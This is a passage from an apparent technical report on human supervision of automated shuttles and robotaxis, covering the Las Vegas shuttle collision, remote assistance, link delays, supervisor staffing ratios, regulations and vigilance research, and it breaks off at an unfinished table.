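The attendant had also noticed the truck and felt the shuttle slowing. As a precaution, he pressed an emergency stop button when the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and moving at about 0.56 mph (0.9 km/h). The button turned off the motor, applied three types of brake and switched on the hazard lights. But the shuttle was about to stop anyway, so pressing the button shortened its travel by at most about ten centimetres.

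The truck kept reversing. Its driver had looked back to the left and was waiting for a pedestrian to clear the alley. The attendant and passengers waved at him, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit it. The collision injured nobody and did only minor damage, and both vehicles stayed in service. Police cited the truck driver for backing into a one-way alley meant only for exiting traffic.

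The shuttle had a horn and could move under manual control, but both required a handheld controller kept in an enclosed storage space at one end of the cabin. The attendant never took it out. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode to move the shuttle but had very little time, and that manual mode was not intended for emergencies. Keolis confirmed that this was its policy.

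The shuttle had room to back up. *NAVYA Shuttle Incidents Show Risks Of Even A Low-Speed Rush To Autonomy* (Niedermeyer, 2019) quotes Jeff Zurschmeide, a journalist on board, who looked back and saw about 20 feet (6 metres) of empty street. If the truck closed the last three metres at a steady pace, it was moving at about 1 km/h. At that speed, backing up six metres would have gained roughly another 20 seconds.

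Sounding the horn would have been even quicker. Investigators placed the truck next to objects of the shuttle's height and width and found that parts of them were visible from the driver's seat, through the windows and in the mirrors, so the driver could have seen the shuttle if something had made him look. He might not have reacted in time, but a horn was more likely to get his attention than people waving behind glass.

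The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's decision to back into the alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away for him to finish. It also found that the collision happened partly because the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis had told the US vehicle safety regulator, when it applied to import the shuttle, that trained drivers would be in a position to take control if needed. The attendant was trained and was in the same small cabin as the controller, but he was not holding it, and company policy discouraged him from using it.

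Keolis later told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout. That would have put the horn within reach. The NTSB report does not mention any change to the policy on using manual mode in emergencies.

### What a stop leaves undone

Stopping removes a hazard that comes from the vehicle's own movement. It does not help when a truck is reversing towards the vehicle or there is a fire on board, and it makes things worse on a railway crossing. Niedermeyer argues that the Navya shuttle's only response to trouble was to stop, and that being able to back up would have prevented the Las Vegas collision.

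The stop button might also have prevented the collision if the attendant had pressed it much earlier. Stopping 15 metres from the truck would have meant a short wait, but it would have left the driver more room to finish reversing. To stop that early, the attendant would have had to know that the shuttle would otherwise continue to within three metres of the truck, and judge that this was too close while the truck was reversing. Supervisors need to learn such programmed distances in training because ordinary driving doesn't teach them.

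A horn is the simplest addition to a stop button. It can warn other people while the automated driving system continues to drive, and an unnecessary hoot does little harm. But an attendant may hoot when there is only time to brake, or startle someone into stepping the wrong way. If attendants use the horn constantly, people along the route may learn to ignore it. In Las Vegas, the horn was on the same device as the driving controls, so putting away the controls also put away the horn. A separate horn button beside the stop button would have solved that problem without giving the attendant any more power to drive.

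Reversing lets the vehicle move away from something approaching the front, but it can endanger people behind. An attendant watching a truck through the front window has their back to anyone standing at the rear. The Queensland figures on low-speed run-overs suggest that a small child there is in danger even at walking pace. Either end of the Navya shuttle could serve as the front, so designers of a vehicle like that could offer a limited retreat command. The attendant would decide whether to back away, and the vehicle would move only if its sensors detected a clear path. A sensor fault could still make that check unreliable.

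Steering lets a supervisor go round an obstacle or clear a lane. Braking usually works better at shuttle speeds, so steering is mainly useful for moving a vehicle that has already stopped somewhere dangerous. But steering takes the vehicle off its mapped path, possibly into the way of traffic that the supervisor has not checked for. On a shuttle that runs in both directions, an attendant using a handheld controller while facing backwards may also confuse left and right.

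Door controls can let passengers escape from a fire or smoke, but they can also let passengers out into traffic. In Las Vegas, seven passengers would probably have been in more danger climbing out beside a reversing truck than they were in their seats. A door command that works only when the vehicle is stationary prevents falls from a moving shuttle, but the road outside may still be unsafe.

Manual driving also creates a risk that the supervisor will be wrong about who is driving. The Navya controller had two safeguards against this. The attendant had to press two buttons to return the shuttle to automated mode, which made an accidental return less likely. Releasing the control button applied the emergency brake, so the shuttle would stop if the attendant dropped the controller. But it would also brake if the attendant's thumb slipped off the button, and a sudden stop can make standing passengers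 fall.

Designers also need to decide whether collision avoidance stays on in manual mode. Leaving it on may block a movement the supervisor wants, such as driving over a pile of leaves that the sensors treat as an obstacle, but switching it off removes its protection against steering mistakes. Either way, a stop control and a horn within immediate reach seem worth having on most slow shuttles. Reverse and steering controls are harder to justify unless the supervisor can see where the vehicle is going and has practised using them.

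### Why attendants intervene

Schrank (2024) distinguishes interventions that the automation requests from those that an on-board operator starts, for example by aborting a manoeuvre when something goes wrong. Only the second kind can deal with a silent failure before the vehicle hits something.

Many interventions in shuttle trials have little to do with an imminent collision. In Arlington, grass cuttings and other obstacles on the path frequently made the shuttle stop or drop out of automated mode. The shuttle also had trouble on narrow stretches of path, and it lost its satellite position under a bridge, where attendants sometimes switched to manual to get it through. In Las Vegas, the shuttle could not leave its programmed path, so the attendant had to steer it round stopped vehicles and then return it to automated mode.

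In a Danish trial, attendants known as stewards approved the shuttle's decisions in traffic, according to *User perspectives and interactions with road users*. Requiring approval can prevent harm if the steward sees a cyclist that the system has missed, but a steward who approves a move too quickly can cause harm.

These interventions mostly keep the service running. A shuttle that stops for grass needs help often, but the number of such stops is weak evidence of whether its attendant could prevent or soften a collision. Frequent stops may even make a dangerous mistake more likely, because an attendant who has cleared the vehicle to continue past grass many times may do the same when the obstacle is a person.

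The usual measure makes it hard to tell how often attendants intervene to reduce harm, because it mixes different kinds of events. Arlington counted "disengagements", meaning times when automated driving was switched off. AVSC avoids the word because people also use it when the human takes over for unrelated reasons, such as the end of a planned test or a rest break. Two shuttles could have the same disengagement rate even if one attendant mostly drove round parked vans and the other mostly prevented collisions.

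Better records would help investigators work out whether a supervisor's stop command made any difference or, as in Las Vegas, arrived when the vehicle was about to stop anyway. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) recommends that trial vehicles log every intervention by the supervisor and its time, along with speed, braking, steering and whether the vehicle was in automated mode. For an incident, it suggests keeping data from at least the 30 seconds before and the 15 seconds after, with 50 readings a second. Investigators would still need video to tell what the supervisor could see.

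In July 2019, one of two Navya shuttles that Vienna was testing was involved in a collision that injured a 30-year-old woman's knee. The EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *Vienna trains operators for driverless buses* (2018) had reported that each shuttle would always have a trained operator on board. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Bus Hits Pedestrian in Vienna, Halting Trials* (2019) cited the Austrian broadcaster ORF as saying that the shuttle struck her while travelling at 12 km/h. But the city's transport company said that witnesses had seen her walk into the side of the moving shuttle while wearing headphones and looking at her phone, according to AFP's *'Smartphone zombie' halts Vienna driverless bus test* (2019).

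How much the operator could have done depends on which account is right. If the front of the shuttle hit her, stopping earlier might have prevented the collision or reduced the impact speed. If she walked into its side, the operator would have had to look sideways and guess that she would not stop. She might not have heard a horn through her headphones. The transport company said that the shuttle stopped by itself after contact, which suggests that the operator did not stop it first. The company suspended the trials during the investigation. No published finding appears to settle which account is right, so Vienna provides little evidence for or against having an operator on board.

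### Standards for on-board test operators

AVSC's guide on supervising tests of Level 4 and 5 vehicles on public roads uses SAE International's definition of an in-vehicle fallback test driver, who must be able to respond to unexpected behaviour with controls for braking, accelerating, steering and selecting a gear. An attendant who can only press a stop button does not meet this definition, and one whose controller is in a cupboard meets it formally but not in practice.

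AVSC also says the test driver's sole responsibility is to operate the vehicle safely. It rules out personal phones, eating and headphones, and limits conversation to safe operation. A shuttle attendant who greets passengers and answers their questions cannot follow that advice. An operator could put a second employee on board to look after passengers, but on a 15-person shuttle that would take up another place and add to the cost of a small service.

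The recommended training starts with ordinary driving and moves on to the automated system. Candidates should have held a licence for at least three years. They practise emergency manoeuvres on a closed course. Instructors also introduce faults there that the automated system cannot handle, so that trainees learn to recognise them and take over. AVSC advises against ever introducing such faults on public roads. Trainees must pass written and practical tests before they begin supervised work in traffic, and they should return for refresher training.

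By comparison, new attendants in Arlington took a five-hour course, which covered starting the vehicle, changing modes, evacuating passengers and calling security. The course did not break these recommendations, because it predates AVSC's guide and the shuttle ran on an off-street path. The city also had high turnover among attendants, which it attributed partly to irregular hours and low pay. High turnover means that more of the attendants on duty are new to the vehicle.

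SAE International's *J3018* (2020), its guidance on road tests of prototype vehicles, recommends pairing novice testers with experienced ones. In July 2026 SAE added *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), which sets out skills exams through which individual test drivers can earn a certificate. Employers can use the certificate levels when they recruit. The Las Vegas attendant already held a commercial driving licence, but certification cannot make up for a poor cabin layout.

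AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated operation as a starting point, though complex routes or tired drivers may call for more. Without a relief operator, the vehicle would be out of service for about a ninth of the time. AVSC sets no maximum shift because there is no definitive research. It tells companies to write their own limits in line with rules for other transport workers. The American limits it cites include eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, ten hours of driving for bus drivers and 12 hours in any 24 for railway staff. Those jobs usually involve more activity than watching a shuttle drive itself, so the limits may be too long for someone whose attention fades.

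British guidance deals more directly with the controls. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) applies to trials in which someone on board continuously monitors the vehicle and can intervene immediately. It requires a safety case, a documented argument that the trial is safe, and covers how to show that the override controls are reliable enough to count as a safety measure, including in emergencies. ISHN's *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation* (2025) lists the design of those controls among the main changes in the 2026 edition. An operator that stored the controller out of reach and discouraged its use in emergencies would struggle to show that it was reliable enough. BSI's companion document, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, covers training supervisors, including for vehicles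 with unconventional controls.

The Department for Transport's 2023 code requires supervisors of trials to have a full view of the road ahead and be able to take control at all times. It makes an exception for vehicles limited to 15 mph (24 km/h) away from public roads, where the supervisor needs only an emergency stop. That is reasonable for hazards the vehicle creates by moving. But trucks also reverse in depots, car parks and private yards, where a supervisor with only a stop button would be no better off than the attendant was in Las Vegas. Officials revised the code in June 2026 to simplify and clarify its requirements for safety drivers, according to the update history of the department's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

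Britain now also has a pilot scheme for vehicles with no safety driver. *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), government guidance from March, distinguishes these pilots from trials under the code, which still need someone who is ready, able and willing to resume control. The code allows that person to be outside the vehicle, provided they can take control when necessary.

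## Supervising from a distance: authority, delay and the number of vehicles per person

A supervisor outside the vehicle sees only what the cameras send and can give only commands the software accepts. Operators use remote staff in several ways that sound alike but protect people very differently when something goes wrong.

### Watching, advising and driving

| Arrangement | What prompts the supervisor to act | What the supervisor can do | Protection against a silent failure |
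|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching with a stop command | Something looks wrong on the screen | Stop the vehicle | Some, if the supervisor is looking at that vehicle in time |
| Assistance on request | A request from the vehicle | Approve a plan, suggest a path, sometimes order a stop | None, unless a session happens to be open |
| Remote driving | A handover, usually of a stopped vehicle | Steer, brake and accelerate | None before the handover |

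Continuous watching comes closest to having an attendant on board. The supervisor keeps a vehicle's video on screen and can stop it without waiting for a warning.

Most American companies have chosen assistance on request instead. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that its remote staff advise a truck only when it sends a request, and that the truck follows the advice only if it can do so safely. Robotaxi companies gave him similar accounts. In an example from Motional, a car meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops and sends its remote centre a proposed plan. An agent there approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. In limited circumstances, such as an emergency scene, the agent can also direct the car to stop.

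Remote driving is rarer, and the companies that allow anything like it keep it very slow. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a robotaxi as a last resort, to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but its specially trained staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. By February 2026 they had used the tool only in training.

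### Failures that produce no request

If a fleet had 100 dangerous failures in a year and its software detected 80, a supervisor who waits for requests could influence only those 80. Faster links and more staff would not help with the other 20. The 80 would probably also be less dangerous, because a system that detects a problem will usually slow down or stop the vehicle before anyone answers.

Waymo's cars ask for help in ambiguous situations as well as when they detect a fault, even if they could confidently proceed. That might catch some errors that would otherwise be silent, for example if the system is unsure whether a shape by the kerb is a person. But a system that has confidently classified the person as a shadow sends no request. Even when a car does ask, the advice may come too late, because Waymo's average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds" and the vehicle in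 the worked example reaches the person in 1.73 seconds.

Remote staff cannot always choose when to look at a vehicle. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a vehicle only when the company's software assigns it to them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says that its staff "monitor" the fleet, but also that they are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. Monitoring in this sense does not necessarily mean watching the road ahead of each car.

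Waymo argues against passive monitoring in its letter to Markey and in *Advice, not control* (2026). Its automated driving system does all the real-time driving, including evasive manoeuvres, and the company says remote assistance was never meant for collision avoidance. Waymo also avoids remote driving because of latency. A remote agent only answers a question, usually within seconds, and then returns to a general pool, while the car keeps checking whether the advice still suits the road conditions. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

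This is a good argument against relying on remote staff as the main defence against collisions, but a less convincing one against having them as an additional defence. Remote staff can command a stop without having to steer over a delayed link, and a stop that comes too late to prevent a collision may still make it less severe. Waymo also points to its record of 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers over 127 million miles. That record comes from a service without watchers, so it cannot show how many of the remaining crashes a watcher would have made less severe. The practical objection to watchers is that a fleet would need a great many of them, and most would see nothing happen for very long periods.

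### What the delay costs

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, March 2026) compares the answers of seven companies. Typical one-way delays range from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Stopping a vehicle remotely involves a delay in both directions, because the supervisor must see the problem before sending the command. At 25 km/h, a vehicle travels about 1.7 metres during a one-way delay of 250 milliseconds and 3.5 metres during a round trip of 500 milliseconds.

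| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Distance covered at 25 km/h during a typical round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 1.4–1.9 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not published | 2.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | 2.8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the supervisor, 80 ms back | Not published | 2.6 m |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not published | 3.5 m |
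| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | – |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published | – |

All the distances except Motional's assume that commands take as long to transmit as images. Commands may well be faster, since a stop command contains far less data than video, so the real distances could be shorter.

In the worked example, the vehicle just avoids hitting the person if an on-board supervisor's stop takes effect after 0.86 seconds. If the same supervisor reacts equally fast over a link with a round trip of 300 milliseconds, as for Waymo's American staff, the vehicle hits the person at about 15 km/h. With a round trip of 500 milliseconds, as for Waymo's overseas staff, the impact speed is 19 km/h. If May Mobility's worst-case delay applied in both directions, the vehicle would hit the person at full speed before the stop arrived. None of these companies uses its staff this way, so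 the figures only show how such delays would affect a supervisor watching remotely.

At 10 km/h, a half-second round-trip delay is longer than the whole mitigation interval, so the delay alone can mean that a stop command that would have been just in time does not slow the vehicle before contact. Remote supervision of very slow vehicles therefore depends on spotting the danger early.

Markey's report cites a 2019 study for the claim that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An earlier letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office said only that researchers had found such a delay can reduce driving performance. The report acknowledges that no research or federal standard establishes how much delay is dangerous in remote assistance. The amount surely depends on the task. An extra second hardly matters when an agent is choosing a way round a fallen branch for a waiting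 car, but it can determine whether a watcher stops a moving shuttle in time.

Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than the network, since its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the overseas delay is two-thirds higher. Both points are correct. The overseas link adds 100 milliseconds each way, so a car moving at 25 km/h travels 1.4 metres further during a round trip. That matters for a stop command but very little for advice to a stationary car.

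All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but said that requests per mile have fallen over time and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Motional disclosed how the mix of its remote interactions has changed, but not how many there are. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and about 6% by 2026.

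The missing figures would show how much the service depends on people. They would be less useful for measuring how much harm those people prevent, because they leave out failures that the vehicle does not detect. A better measure of harm prevented would be the number of stops that remote staff ordered before the vehicle detected a problem, along with the speeds and distances involved.

### How many vehicles per person

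In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43. The number of moving vehicles per agent is lower, since the whole fleet is never on the road at once. The company provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour on average. If they worked without pause, 70 agents could give each ride less than two minutes, including time for tasks such as checking whether a car is clean and dealing with the aftermath of collisions. Assigning one person to watch each moving vehicle would bring the payroll closer to that of a taxi company.

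How many vehicles one person can acceptably supervise depends on whether the vehicles can wait for help. A car that has stopped for a closed road usually can, although it may be blocking traffic, but one about to meet a hazard can't. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models the urgent case, in which a vehicle goes through the hazard unsupervised if every supervisor is busy when it needs one.

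Telephone engineers faced the same problem when they had to decide how many lines an exchange needed, and their formula applies here too. Suppose the fleet's needs would keep A supervisors busy on average, and k supervisors are on duty. The share of needs that nobody can attend to is

(Aᵏ/k!) ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ/k!).

This example assumes that each vehicle needs someone's full attention 2% of the time, at random moments. The 2% is invented. With a target of leaving fewer than one need in a hundred unattended, the formula gives the following numbers.

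| Vehicles in service | Average number needing attention | Supervisors required | Vehicles per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 500 | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Sharing supervisors between vehicles helps large fleets a lot but does little for small ones. A campus with five shuttles would need two remote supervisors, each idle 95% of the time. Putting those two people on board the shuttles that run the hardest parts of the route might work just as well.

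Supervision can begin without a request from the vehicle. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) assigns a supervisor whenever an automated vehicle is about to merge and another vehicle is heading for the same merge point. Because the traffic situation triggers the assignment, someone is watching even if the vehicle's software detects no problem. A shuttle operator could apply the idea to a school gate or a busy crossing. This would offer some protection against silent failures at known danger points and take much less supervisor time than watching the whole route, but it would offer no protection elsewhere.

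The formula also assumes that vehicles need help independently of each other. When a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates staffing for driverless taxis whose requests come in groups. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a case in which 147,000 vehicles in the United States need remote drivers at the same time and only 19,072 are available. Operators can't afford enough staff for the worst day, so the vehicles have to be reasonably safe while they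 wait.

Limits on human attention further reduce the number of vehicles one person can supervise. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites an argument that one person cannot help a single vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at once, because understanding one situation takes too much attention. In its framework, a manager oversees the fleet and each remote operator handles one vehicle at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tests operators with parallel requests from vehicles at road works and points to the burden of switching between them. An operator who has just spent 20 seconds on one junction starts the next request knowing nothing about the street it comes from.

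Watching several live feeds for sudden danger is harder still. A supervisor who looks at five screens in turn, for two seconds each, is away from each screen for eight seconds. If a failure appears on a screen while they are looking elsewhere, they will return to it after four seconds on average. In the worked example, the collision would be over by then. So one supervisor may be able to help dozens of vehicles that can wait, but can protect only one or two from a sudden hazard.

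### When the link fails

When the connection drops, a remote supervisor loses the stop command as well as the video. Companies that use remote assistance rely on the vehicle to handle this on its own. Motional's cars move to or stay in a safe position, and stop in a way that suits the road. Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora requires that a truck remain safe if nobody answers its request for assistance, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

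Markey's office somewhat overstates the case when it takes these fallback plans as evidence that the vehicles depend on timely human help. A company may end a trip when the link drops because the vehicle could need advice later, or because the company wants to know where its fleet is, even if the vehicle needs no human at that moment. But the plans assume that the automated driving system is working properly. If the system has a fault it has not detected, losing the link cuts off the one person who might have noticed it.

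Losing the link during remote driving is more serious, because nobody is steering unless the automated driving system takes over again, and the human may have been driving because that system was having difficulty. The usual safeguard is an automatic stop. Braking gently at 2 m/s², a vehicle stops in 5 metres from Tesla's cap of 10 mph. From 50 km/h it would need 48 metres, and no human could steer it around anything in the way.

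Braking harder shortens that distance but can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a driver is following at 25 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 6 m/s². The driver needs a gap of about 10 metres if the vehicle in front also brakes at 6 m/s², but only 3.4 metres if it brakes at 2 m/s².

The California State Assembly's paper cites an analysis that classed 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 as rear-end collisions. The figure doesn't show how many followed hard braking, but in 2023 the US vehicle safety regulator investigated inappropriate hard braking by Cruise robotaxis after several rear-end collisions. It closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. The case didn't involve lost connections, but a vehicle that stops suddenly because it has lost its connection creates the same problem for the driver behind.

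How hard a vehicle brakes should therefore depend on why it is stopping. When a supervisor orders a stop because someone is in the way, hard braking is usually worth the risk. A lost link doesn't suggest that anything is in the way, so a vehicle whose system still works can slow gently, switch on its hazard lights and look for somewhere to stop. It should not brake for very short interruptions, or a shuttle on a campus with patchy reception will keep braking unnecessarily.

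### Closed sites and open roads

People in the industry often suggest that remote supervision suits slow vehicles on closed sites but not faster vehicles on open roads. The arithmetic partly supports this for a supervisor who watches and can command a stop. If the round-trip delay is half a second and a person is 12 metres ahead, the supervisor must react and the brakes must engage within 3.5 seconds at 10 km/h, but within only 0.36 seconds at 25 km/h. At 50 km/h the vehicle could not stop in time even without any delay.

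But this advantage depends on seeing 12 metres ahead. In a container yard, someone may step out three metres in front of a vehicle doing 10 km/h, and the brakes then have to act within 0.73 seconds. Delay on the link takes up 0.5 seconds of that, leaving 0.23 seconds, which is less time than anyone needs to react. A fence keeps out the public, but there are still workers, forklifts and reversing trucks inside. The site's owner can install a dedicated network, remove obstacles that block the view and separate people from vehicles. These measures probably do more for safety than remote supervision on its own.

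In remote driving, the important speed is the vehicle's speed while the human is in control. Waymo's 2 mph tool is meant for the edge of a fast road, where moving a stopped car out of the traffic lane could prevent a serious collision. At 2 mph, the connection delay barely affects the supervisor's control. The danger comes from other vehicles, so the time it takes to find an available agent matters much more than a delay of milliseconds in the connection.

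Assistance on request works at any speed because it is not meant to prevent collisions, which is why Aurora can use it for trucks on freeways. It cannot catch a failure that the vehicle does not report, even on a quiet campus.

California's new rules require 10,000 miles of testing with a driver on board before the maker of a low-speed vehicle can apply to go driverless, compared with 50,000 for an ordinary car. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules describes low-speed vehicles as typically serving campuses, business parks and city centres. Low speed reduces the harm from a collision, but it doesn't show whether a remote supervisor could prevent one.

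### What the law requires

Germany's technical supervisors do not have to watch continuously, so the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the link fails. Remote driving, which Germany has allowed since December 2025, is a separate arrangement, and an operator could not treat its technical supervisors as remote drivers just because it had given them a steering wheel.

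Rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 require remote drivers, and remote assistants who only give advice, to have training and a valid driving licence. Both must also be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles.

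During the drafting of the remote-driving rules, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, doubted whether they were adequate. It disputed the state's view that a remote driver is "akin to a test driver". That comparison overstates what a remote driver can do, because a test driver in the vehicle feels it move and brakes without a network delay.

California officials first wanted all remote staff to work in the state. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, objected that this had no apparent safety benefit and that companies could not expand across the country if every state did the same. The final rules accept foreign licences, so staff can work abroad. Florida, by contrast, requires remote operators to be in the United States.

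Several of California's new rules respond to blocked streets. Since July 2026, operators have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must also direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. Companies must report when a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human to drive it away, but they no longer have to report disengagements. The new reporting categories do not separately identify stops that a remote supervisor ordered after spotting a danger, so the state will learn more about stranded vehicles than about collisions that supervisors made less severe.

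A California bill, SB 1246, proposed a minimum of one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger vehicles, according to the California Legislature. It would have required these staff to work in the United States and hold a California licence. Under that ratio, Waymo would need 600 people on duty for its 3,000 cars in service, instead of 70. China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress, a website that tracks economic and technological trends. A minimum ratio shortens queues, but staff might still not be watching any of the vehicles unless the law also specifies what they must monitor.

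Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that companies would need a licence and an emergency response plan, and that the state would oversee their fleets more closely. These measures address what happens in the hours after a vehicle stops in the wrong place more than how to prevent an imminent collision.

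Of the United Kingdom's rules, the code for trials comes closest to requiring a remote supervisor, because it requires a person who can take control but allows that person to be outside the vehicle. Vehicles in the 2026 pilot scheme have no safety driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to take responsibility for vehicles that travel without a responsible driver, but the government has been bringing the Act into force in stages.

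The United States has no federal standard for the delay on a remote link or for the qualifications of remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Senator Edward J. Markey had asked the vehicle safety regulator to investigate. He also announced a bill that would set standards for delay, location and qualifications and require companies to report on their remote operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He argues in part that vehicles do not always reject bad advice, as when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

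## Keeping the supervisor attentive when failures are rare

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the supervisor is looking when something goes wrong. This is hardest to guarantee when the vehicle works well, because the supervisor may go for weeks without seeing a dangerous failure. Attention drops within minutes, trust in the vehicle grows over months, and someone who isn't driving easily loses track of what is happening on the road.

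### Watching for something that rarely happens

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long period. Psychologists have studied its decline since the 1940s, when Mackworth's experiments on radar operators showed that people miss more signals the longer they watch. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when signals are rare and the task demands little, as on a quiet campus loop.

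Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in a driving simulator. Participants sat in an automated car for 40 minutes and watched for road hazards. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and tended to react more slowly as the drive went on. They also found the task stressful.

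Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up with 60 drivers. The simulated car drove through fog at 60 mph, passing other cars that had stopped at junctions. About one in 19 of these was a hazard, sticking out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Each car was visible for a third of a second. Drivers detected a smaller share of the hazards in the second ten minutes than in the first, with no clear further drop after that. Those who passed a car every two seconds detected a smaller share than those who passed one every four seconds. False alarms also fell during the drive, so part of the decline in detection may have been a growing reluctance to press the button.

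The participants were mostly students, and the hazards were much harder to spot than a pedestrian 12 metres in front of a shuttle, so the size of the decline is weak evidence about shuttle attendants. Its timing is more worrying, because it began within 20 minutes even though a hazard appeared every 38 or 75 seconds on average. In tests on real roads, drivers' performance on a detection task also worsened more over time under partial automation than in manual driving.

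Researchers disagree about why supervisors' attention lapses. Some blame boredom, which suggests giving supervisors more to do, while others blame the exhaustion of constant watching, which suggests giving them less. The results of the 60-driver experiment support the exhaustion explanation, since drivers did worse when the watching was more demanding. But the cause may depend on the job. An attendant on an empty path probably has too little to do, while a remote supervisor with five live video feeds probably has too much.

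### Trust and lost context

A well-rested supervisor may still stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Researchers call this automation complacency. It develops because nothing goes wrong nearly every time the supervisor looks away.

In a study at Macquarie University in Australia, people using automated driving overestimated how aware they were of the situation and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*). An operator therefore can't rely on asking attendants whether they feel alert.

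A driver has to keep track of a cyclist behind a parked van to steer past safely, but a supervisor who has just looked up may not know the cyclist is there. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which a car's lane-keeping failed without warning. Drivers who had been busy with something else responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary drivers, and studies of people who supervise vehicles for a living are scarce. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 working safety drivers about how they cope with defective software and adjust their view of the vehicle. Such interviews don't measure how many failures supervisors miss, and there appear to be no published detection rates for shuttle attendants or remote robotaxi staff.

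Expert opinion is the best available guide to how attentive remote staff will be. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on self-driving car safety, expects people watching remotely for problems to become complacent too. He adds in Embedded Online Conference's *Truths and Myths about Automated Vehicle Safety* that one person watching four cars will supervise them less well.

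### Koopman's supervision curve

Koopman has also argued that road testing can become more dangerous as the technology improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the vehicle and its supervisor as a single system. A dangerous failure leads to harm only if the supervisor also fails to deal with it, so

rate of unhandled failures = rate of dangerous failures × probability that the supervisor misses one.

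A supervisor "misses" a failure by not noticing it, reacting too late or doing the wrong thing. Koopman argues that misses become more likely as failures become rarer, because supervisors pay less attention, so better software may not always make testing safer.

He describes five stages. In the first, the vehicle fails every few seconds, and no responsible company would test it on public roads. In the second, it works most of the time but fails often enough that the supervisor expects trouble and stays alert, so the main risks are choosing the wrong response and getting tired. The third stage is the most dangerous because failures are rare enough for the supervisor's mind to wander but common enough to cause a lot of harm. In the fourth, failures are very rare and the vehicle usually detects them in time to warn the supervisor, so even a fairly inattentive person can cope. In the fifth, the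 vehicle is thought to almost never fail, and the supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Dangerous failures per 1,000 hours | Chance that the supervisor misses one | Failures handled per 1,000 hours | Failures missed per 1,000 hours |
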